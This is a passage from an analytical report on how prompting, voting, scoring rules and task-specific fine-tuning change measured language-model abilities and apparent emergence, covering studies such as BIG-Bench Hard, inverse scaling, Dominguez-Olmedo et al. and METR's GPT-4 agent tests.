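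Voting also widened the gap between models. On GSM8K it added 17.9 points for PaLM, which scored 56.5% without voting in this run, and 3.2 points for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model that started at 4.1%. Wang and colleagues say the gain grows with scale, which is true in percentage points, but relative to its starting score UL2 improved by 78% and PaLM by 32%.

### BIG-Bench Hard and the Web of Lies

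BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many research groups. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected the tasks that were hardest for language models and retested models on them using worked examples. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) describes the selection. Suzgun's team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, and kept only those marked by multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard, range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions.

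The 23 tasks were included only if models answering directly had scored below the average rater, so those low scores are not a finding. This selection also favours tasks that the direct prompt suits badly, so written steps probably raise the average score more on these tasks than on BIG-Bench as a whole. Even within the set, the gains were uneven. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the published scores and found that Codex, OpenAI's model trained on computer code, gained more than PaLM, mainly on the algorithmic tasks. On the language tasks, Codex's gains were mediocre and some of its scores fell.

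On several tasks, worked examples turned a flat scaling curve into a steep one, and Web of Lies is the cleanest case. A typical question might run: Ana tells the truth; Ben says Ana lies; Carla says Ben lies; Dev says Carla tells the truth; does Dev tell the truth? With direct answers, models of every size stayed at about 50%, which is chance. With written steps, scores climbed from about 45% for the smallest model to about 100% for the largest. (A BIG-Bench Hard task has at most about 250 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the smallest model's 45% is hard to tell from guessing.)

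It is tempting to conclude that the task needs more steps in sequence than a direct answer allows. But Web of Lies is much easier than the shuffling of five objects. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if person $i$ lies and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if person $i$ accuses the person before of lying. A person lies exactly when their statement is false, so

$$\ell_i=\ell_{i-1}+a_i \pmod 2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ell_n=\ell_1+a_2+\dots+a_n \pmod 2.$$

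All that matters is whether the number of accusations is odd or even. In the example, Ana is truthful and there are two accusations, so Dev tells the truth.

A two-layer circuit can compute parity for any number of inputs. In the first layer, gate $k$ switches on if at least $k$ inputs are on. If $s$ inputs are on, then exactly the first $s$ gates are on, and the alternating sum $g_1-g_2+g_3-\dots$ is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. A single gate in the second layer outputs this sum. Parity is therefore in TC⁰, and the theorems that rule out direct answers to long shuffles do not apply to it. For short chains, even a lookup table would work, because ten people allow only 1,024 different questions.

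The flat curve must therefore have another cause. Most likely, the models never learned the shortcut, or learned it but did not apply it to stories about liars. The coin-flip task is also a parity problem. Without written steps, PaLM 540B solved it when the test questions had two possible flips, like the examples in its prompt, but failed on questions with more. Two possible flips allow only four cases, which a handful of examples can cover, so PaLM may have matched cases without computing parity. With written steps, it still got 88% on questions with four possible flips.

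Kojima and colleagues found a similar result on a task with three shuffled objects, which also has a shortcut that avoids working through a long sequence. text-davinci-002 scored 31.3% when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 52.4% when it thought step by step. A fixed number of layers would be enough in principle for both tasks, but the models still scored near chance when they answered directly. Writing out the steps let them apply a rule to one person or one swap at a time, instead of relying on a shortcut they had not learned or did not use.

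### Curves that fell

On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition announced in 2022, collected eleven such tasks. One of them, Redefine, includes questions that ask the model to treat a number such as 998+109 as text, do no computation, and give the first digit. The intended answer in this example is 9. A model that is good at arithmetic may add the numbers, get 1,107 and answer 1.

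Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on all eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the competition. With the competition's own prompts, scores still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The team suggested that each task contains a distractor, such as the addition in Redefine, but did not test this explanation. In their account, small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium ones do the distractor, and the largest can ignore it.

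Adding one solved example to the prompt, without any reasoning, stopped all four remaining declines. Three of the curves became U-shaped, and the curve for Redefine became flat. When the example included reasoning, scores on four tasks rose with each increase in model size, and on a fifth, a test of the logical rule modus tollens, PaLM scored close to 100% at all sizes. Redefine was one of the four, but the reasoning raised only the largest model's score on it, by about 6 points, and lowered the smaller models' scores.

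These reversals show that the direction of a fixed-protocol curve may reveal little about the models, but they are weaker evidence of hidden ability than the GSM8K results. For Redefine, the reasoning in the example explains that a number viewed as text needs no addition. This gives away the trick in the question, much as the "yo be real" prompt warned GPT-3 about nonsense. Wei, Kim and colleagues also scored the chain-of-thought runs differently, requiring an exact match on a written answer instead of taking the option with the highest probability. On several of the tasks described as "U-shaped", the largest model still scored close to the smallest one, or below chance.

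### Bad logic in the examples

Worked examples can raise a model's scores even when their reasoning is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with Codex on all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They rewrote the examples so that the answers stayed correct but the reasoning did not. One example claimed that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" simplifies to "not True". On average, Codex scored almost as well with the invalid examples as with valid ones, and better with either than when it answered directly. This is evidence against the idea that worked examples help because a model learns the reasoning in them. The team also found mistakes in three of the original prompts, including one that gave –61 times –3 as 123 instead of 183.

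The result concerns the reasoning in the prompt and does not show that Codex's own reasoning was faulty. A model that learned from the examples only to write out steps could still write good ones. The faulty examples also kept much useful content. The one about negatives, for instance, began by correctly stating the order in which to apply "not", "and" and "or". Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, so it is unknown whether others would do as well with faulty examples.

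Examples can still mislead a model about the form of the answer. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense and then asked it arithmetic questions. On a multiple-choice test, these examples raised its score from 22.4% to 31.9%, not far below the 39.0% it got with arithmetic examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they raised its score only from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples. The format of an example seems to matter more than its logic, which supports Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples mostly indicate which existing skill to use.

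### Which tasks gain

The early studies concentrated on arithmetic and puzzles. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, scores rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

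Published comparisons may favour tasks where the method works, so the team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on common sense, reading comprehension or language understanding. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Tasks that need several steps apparently don't always benefit, since MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to chain several facts, showed no overall improvement.

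Sprague and colleagues split problem solving into two stages: translating the problem into formal statements, and solving those statements. Having the model write out its steps helped mostly with the solving. A model did better still when it wrote the formal statements and passed them to a solver program.

For tasks outside mathematics and logic, chain-of-thought prompting would probably have raised a model's direct-answer score from before 2025 only slightly. Other changes to the protocol may still matter for these tasks.

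### Models that already reason in steps

By 2024, developers were training models on step-by-step solutions, and many chatbots wrote out their working without being asked. Developers then built reasoning models, which they train to produce a long chain of thought before every answer. A user who tells one of these models to "think step by step" is asking for something it already does.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* includes one such model, OpenAI's o3 Mini. Across its six models and seven benchmarks, the average score was 60.5% with the baseline prompt, 61.4% with a tidier template that gave the same instruction, and 66.2% when that template also asked for reasoning. Prompts from two programs that automatically searched for better instructions and examples reached 66.3%. Once a prompt asks for reasoning, improving it further seems to raise scores very little on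 average.

o3 Mini averaged 70.9% with the baseline, 73.2% with the plain template and 72.7% with reasoning requested, so the request for reasoning added nothing beyond the plain template. The model was still sensitive to the rest of the prompt. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the plain template alone raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%, though some baseline scores came from the public leaderboard, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the study ran without its reasoning mode, rose from 21.0% with the baseline to 35.3% with reasoning requested on a test of medical calculations, while o3 Mini scored 34.0% and 34.2%. A direct-answer protocol would have shown o3 Mini 13 points ahead on that test, a lead that disappears when the prompt asks for reasoning.

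The pattern across model sizes has also reversed since 2022, when written steps hurt most models below 10 billion parameters. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, gained the most of the six models. Asking it for reasoning raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 41.7% to 66.2%. The six models come from five developers and don't form a scaling curve, but one counterexample is enough to show that the threshold near 100 billion parameters depended on how developers trained models in 2022. Newer small models have probably seen far more worked solutions in training.

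Few-shot examples appear to do little for frontier models on unfamiliar tasks. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems in five languages that almost nobody uses, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best model solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 6.2% of them in any of the obscure languages, even with full documentation for the language in the prompt. Adding three solved examples made no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.505$).

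The paper reports a gain from examples of 0.8 percentage points, in one place as the average and in another as the maximum. Its results table supports neither. Across five models and five languages, the models solved 26 problems in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 in 2,000 with them, an average gain of 0.25 points. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where it solved seven problems instead of two. With so few problems solved, the safest reading is that examples did not greatly improve the models' performance, and that the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

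By contrast, Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 experiment in which examples raised scores in Pyth, a more familiar language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. They suggest that examples work when they connect a new notation to something the model knows well. If so, few-shot prompting mostly brings out what the model learned in training, and can do little when a language is truly foreign to it.

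### What the fixed weights leave open

PaLM received no further training between scoring 12.5% and 74.4% on GSM8K, so new training cannot explain the rise. Extra computation is harder to rule out, because a worked solution uses many more tokens than a direct answer, and forty solutions use forty times as many as one. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both protocols the same computation, for instance by combining direct answers to many different prompts. The row of dots used by Wei, Wang and colleagues equalised only part of the computation. The rise therefore reflects both ability the model already had and computation that the direct protocol did not provide.

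Two curves from one family also don't show how much of the progress between model generations comes from better protocols, because that takes a second model. Wang and colleagues report all four scores for two versions of Codex that they list at the same size. On GSM8K with worked examples, the older version scored 14.6% with one answer and 23.4% with voting, and the newer one scored 60.1% and 78.0%. Voting accounts for 8.8 or 17.9 points of the total rise of 63.4 (14% or 28%), depending on whether it is added to the older or the newer version. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, the better prompt accounted for 44% or 84%. OpenAI's changes to the model accounted for most of the rise in the Codex comparison, but both versions already had worked examples, and a comparison that began with direct answers might divide the rise differently.

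In the GSM8K experiments, answers under both prompts were also marked only on the final number. When Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions, they judged 46% almost correct, apart from an arithmetic slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step.

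## Do sudden rises survive a change of scoring rule or equal task training?

Researchers have tested two explanations for emergence in some detail. One is that the scoring gives no credit for almost correct answers. The other is that training prepared some models better than others for the kind of task in the test, so a score near chance may reflect an unfamiliar format.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the examples that made emergence famous. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They measured scale mainly in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores stayed close to zero until they jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP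 (13 billion parameters) for GPT-3 models and at 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA models. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP but scored far above chance at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

Wei, Tay and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and their own list shows how much it depends on the protocol. Few-shot addition of four- and five-digit numbers emerged at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, with the largest GPT-3. Eight-digit addition, a harder task, emerged with about 3,500 times less training compute, at 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out intermediate steps. The list also has Word in Context emerging at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with PaLM 540B, which used eight times the compute of GPT-3. Yet Gwern had already pointed to good scores on that task from GPT-3 with better prompts.

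### Ten tokens in a row

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is scored as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $a$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $a^{10}$.

| Per-token accuracy | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
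| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Moving from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but raises the exact-match rate by only 11 points, while moving from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half and raises the rate by 49 points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built an explanation of emergence on this arithmetic. (Schaeffer also led the study of worked examples with faulty logic.) They assume that a model's loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For an answer of $T$ tokens and positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$,

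$$\ell(N)=\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad a=e^{-\ell(N)},\qquad \text{exact match}\approx a^{T}=e^{-T\,\ell(N)}.$$

The exact-match rate reaches 37% when the loss has fallen to $1/T$, which happens at $N=c\,T^{1/\alpha}$. The ability to give longer correct answers therefore seems to emerge at larger scales, although nothing sudden happens inside the model. The formula treats errors as independent, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede they are not. If a model's errors always occurred together, the exact-match rate would equal $a$, and this source of suddenness would disappear.

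They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly. The rise became gradual when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to reach the right answer. They also generated more test questions, and on these even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. A small test can easily miss this, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% scores zero on 100 questions nine times out of ten.

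This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, because one set of outputs produces both curves. The evidence that it holds more widely is weaker. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found possible emergence in the published BIG-Bench results under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. In a hand-made list of claimed cases, more than 92% were scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two rules overall.

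The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, and calls the cut-off in the BIG-Bench count notably stringent. A curve counts as emergent only if its total rise is more than 100 times its median step from one model size to the next. A curve that climbs from 25% to 75% therefore needs a median step below half a point. On a four-option test with 250 questions, luck moves a guessing model's score by about 3 points, so even a perfectly sudden rise would usually fail. Exact-match tasks pass much more easily, because every model that can't do the task scores exactly zero. The cut-off therefore favours finding emergence under exact match.

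### Thresholds that remain

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because emergence also occurs on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a few answers and doesn't have to get a sequence of tokens right.

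When a multiple-choice question is scored by accuracy, a model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none if that option comes a close second. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On the BIG-Bench tasks they examined, LaMDA's sudden rises disappeared.

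Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, got a different result by changing the horizontal axis as well. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on one mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted their scores on twelve benchmarks against pretraining loss, the average loss per token on the training text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

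On the two multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only in the range of 0.75 or worse, where a model can improve just by becoming less certain. With four options, a model that is always certain of a random one averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting better at the task, unless it also beats the score for spreading the probability evenly.

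This threshold, a loss of 2.2, is specific to one corpus and one way of splitting text into tokens, so it can't be applied to models that use different ones. Its cause is also unclear. Du and colleagues suggest task difficulty, because scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples.

More recent work on training also suggests that scoring rules don't explain every sudden rise. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. The point at which the rise occurs varies with the random starting weights, including in the public Pythia models. An estimate of where the rise begins may therefore depend partly on chance if it uses only one training run per model size. Loss can fall smoothly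 even when individual skills appear abruptly, because many small jumps at different times average out to a smooth curve.

Even where the scoring rule explains a sudden rise, exact match may be the measure that matters, because a program with one wrong line may be useless to the person who asked for it. Partial credit can show that progress towards a working program was gradual, and perhaps predictable, but the programs can still become useful suddenly.

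### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) kept accuracy as the measure but changed how they prepared the models. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark when training a model, for example by adding question-and-answer data to the pretraining text or choosing the text mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but think it makes scores hard to compare.

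They tested 56 base models (models without declared instruction or chat tuning), from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, because technical reports from about then start to mention practices of this kind. Qwen, for instance, included instruction data in pretraining. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted the regression

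$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The line is flat until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. (The regression allows only a difference in level between the two groups. If newer models also had a steeper slope or an earlier onset, $\theta$ would average over it.)

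The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. On MMLU the older models were now half a point ahead. They had gained a lot from the fine-tuning, some rising from chance to well above it, while the newer models had gained little. To check that the settings didn't favour older models, the team searched for the best learning rate for the newer models only, which put the newer models half a point ahead on MMLU.

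The two-by-two test here compares older and newer models under the standard protocol and after fine-tuning. The newer models lead on MMLU by 7 points under the standard protocol, and the gap is about zero after equal training. Almost the whole lead is an interaction between model and protocol, so the credit the newer models get depends on which change is counted first.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of older models for one pass through the task data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups were fine-tuned further, the gap shrank to about 0.6 points. In another check, a classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score distinguished newer from older models with 73.9% accuracy. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, its accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance.

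### Picking a letter or completing a sentence

The paper's most revealing experiment needs no fine-tuning. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options, and the model picks one. A cloze test gives the model only the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer as a continuation. MMLU normally uses multiple choice. Cloze tests are normally used for ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a described situation.

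On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in their usual form, newer and older models differed by 0.1 and 1.2 points at equal compute, and neither difference was significant. Rewriting the same questions as multiple choice put the newer models ahead by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to a cloze test cut the gap from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8.

Leaked test questions are therefore unlikely to have caused the MMLU lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in both formats. Newer models also seem to have had no more knowledge than older ones at equal compute, and to have been mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. The standard MMLU score was a poor lower bound on an older model's knowledge, because it also depended on how well the model handled the format.

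### Less progress per unit of compute

To measure progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all of them. They took the area between the two lines as the improvement since November 2023. Equal task training shrank it from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU, the sixfold reduction the paper emphasises, and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, a reduction of about fivefold.

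This comparison counts only pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B (2024) performs about as well as Llama 2 70B (2023) and took similar compute to train, so by this measure it is no advance. But it has about a ninth of the parameters and takes much less compute to run.

The gap also doesn't close on every benchmark. Newer models led by smaller margins on five further tests, and fine-tuning on the same two datasets removed the lead on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On BIG-Bench Hard, 1.5 of 2.5 points remained, no longer significant. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, from 1.6 to 1.3. Both of these remained significant. (The text of the paper gives the reductions as 19% for MMLU-Pro and 33% for MATH, but the plotted values imply the reverse.)

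The team suspects that its data was a poor match for these two tests, since most of its multiple-choice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. With the MMLU-Pro questions cut to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and not significant, which supports the suspicion for that test. There was no such check for MATH, so the remaining gap there could be real progress.

All of this concerns open models from 2021 to mid-2024, not the later reasoning models, whose developers put far more effort into post-training.

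### A threshold that moves with training

Fine-tuning also moved the point of emergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models and estimated this point with a separate fit at each of several stages.

| Task examples seen | MMLU onset (FLOP) | GSM8K onset (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
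| 320,000 | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The MMLU onset fell by a factor of 23 and the GSM8K onset by a factor of 17. MMLU accuracy also became easier to predict from compute. A straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The Pythia models had all scored at chance on MMLU, so the benchmark could not show whether making them larger helped. After fine-tuning, they followed about the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

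Emergence persisted when MMLU and the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag were scored by Brier score. With cloze prompts, the curves were smoother even under plain accuracy. On these benchmarks, the sudden rise seems to come much more from the question format than from the scoring rule.

### Predicting a rise before it happens

If fine-tuning moves the onset to weaker models, it might show today what larger models will be able to do later. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and plotted their scores against pretraining loss. On four benchmarks, scores stayed flat and then rose for both prompted and fine-tuned models, but the rise began in weaker models after fine-tuning. With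 more fine-tuning data, it began in even weaker ones.

The method reverses that movement. The team fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data $D$ and fitted the loss at which the bend occurs as

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives a prediction for models with no fine-tuning. The larger models supplied the true onsets, and all four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, on a scale where the checkpoints ranged over several tenths.

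Snell and colleagues left out the stronger checkpoints to test how far in advance the method could predict emergence. It worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which emergence occurred on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability). On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although the predictions on either side of it succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast the short warning of a factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI has reported for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

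They also used the method to predict performance on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems on the first attempt. They predicted that a larger model trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because Meta never released such a model.

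A forecast of this kind holds only for the protocol used to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives adding large numbers as an example of an unpredictable ability, because scores had not risen gradually with scale but jumped when people prompted models to work step by step. A scaling law fitted to direct answers would not have predicted that jump, because a new prompt caused it. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

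### Did the examples teach the task?

The main objection to the equal-training experiments is that fine-tuning on 100,000 questions or 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model the task, so a high score afterwards would not show what the model could do before. Worse, fine-tuning might erase differences between models whatever their cause. Equal training also removed gaps of 9 and 12 points between models trained on both English and Chinese and models trained mainly on English. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues present this as a robustness check, but the gaps would also disappear if fine-tuning erased all differences between models.

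Equal task training clearly doesn't remove all differences between models. After fine-tuning, scores still rose steeply with pretraining compute, and the regression explained 99% of the variation on MMLU. The weakest of the checkpoints that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned still scored near the floor, so the examples could not teach the task to every model.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) provides more evidence that fine-tuned scores reflect something already in the model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned 61 models, none above 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking before and after fine-tuning, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and –1 for reversed ones. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means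 two benchmarks ordered a random pair of models the same way about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

In one of the plotted rankings, Qwen2.5-14B came second before fine-tuning and its instruction-tuned version came 24th. After fine-tuning, they came third and fourth, as one would expect of two models with the same pretraining. Among base models, the loss on ordinary text before fine-tuning also predicted benchmark scores afterwards, which suggests that those scores don't mostly reflect the fine-tuning data.

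The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks with anomalies such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any method that makes scores follow size more closely will make rankings agree. Two of the three authors also worked on the test-task study, so this is not an independent replication but an extension by the same group. The shift in onset has better support, because Snell and colleagues found it separately.

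None of this fully distinguishes revealing an existing ability from teaching a new one, because a better-prepared model also learns more from the same task training. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

The answer probably differs between the two main benchmarks. On MMLU, the cloze test removed the newer models' lead without changing any weights, and training on 64,000 questions from other tests is unlikely to have taught the content of 57 subjects. Most of the older models' gain on MMLU came from handling the format better, since they already knew many of the answers.

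There is no comparable test on GSM8K, where the onset fell by a factor of only 2.4 after 16,000 examples, compared with 12 on MMLU, although examples in the two datasets are about equally long. This is consistent with models learning a format quickly and mathematics gradually, so some of the gain on GSM8K is probably added ability.

The claim that training on the test task explains newer models' whole lead is less certain on GSM8K than on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that other causes account for –0.4 points of the lead on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Two standard errors on GSM8K is more than 6 points, so other causes could account for up to a third of the 19-point lead. The estimates also depend on the assumptions that fine-tuning after pretraining has the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining, and that every model saw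 enough examples that more would make no difference.

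## Does post-training reveal an ability or add one?

Fine-tuning every model on the same mathematics problems did not show how much of the gain on GSM8K was new learning. Two kinds of study get closer to an answer. Some follow a single base model through its later training, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the result. Others start with a model in which the testers have hidden an ability.

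### From GPT-4's base model to an agent

In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly, such as by running commands on a computer. METR had access to the raw pretrained GPT-4 and the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model. The 195 tasks came from 12 families and ranged from repairing a server to answering graduate-level science questions with web access. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

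With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. This gain from post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then improved the scaffold around the June version by switching to OpenAI's tool-calling format, adding more tools, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

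The 5% is a loose lower bound. METR gave the base model an adjusted prompt that demonstrated how an agent behaves, but spent only a day or two on it, and says that better prompting would probably narrow the gap. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences, because METR kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. On the other hand, the results may understate what post-training can add, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and did not try some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations.

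These results show that post-training mattered a great deal, but not why. An agent that writes its commands in the wrong format can fail a task it otherwise understands, so post-training that taught little more than the format could still produce a large gain. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so such details can make a noticeable difference. To find out whether post-training added an ability, one would need to know whether the base model can succeed even rarely.

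### Counting any success in k attempts

The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $s$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-s)^k.$$

A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a 0.87 probability of getting it right at least once in 100 attempts. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this probability over its questions, with k attempts at each. With $k=256$, a question with a 1% success rate counts for 0.92 and one with a 0.1% success rate for 0.23, so the score is roughly the share of questions that a model can solve at least once in a few hundred attempts.

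Testers don't know $s$. If they draw $n\ge k$ answers and $c$ are correct, putting $c/n$ into the formula gives too low a result on average, because $(1-s)^k$ is a convex function of $s$. An unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. With one correct answer in ten and $k=5$, the estimate is 0.5, since the correct answer is equally likely to fall in either half. The simple formula gives 0.41.

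The measure means little when answers are easy to guess. On a four-option question, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Guessing can also work on the AIME, an American mathematics contest popular as a benchmark. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Programming problems are much harder to guess, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

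### Base models against their trained versions

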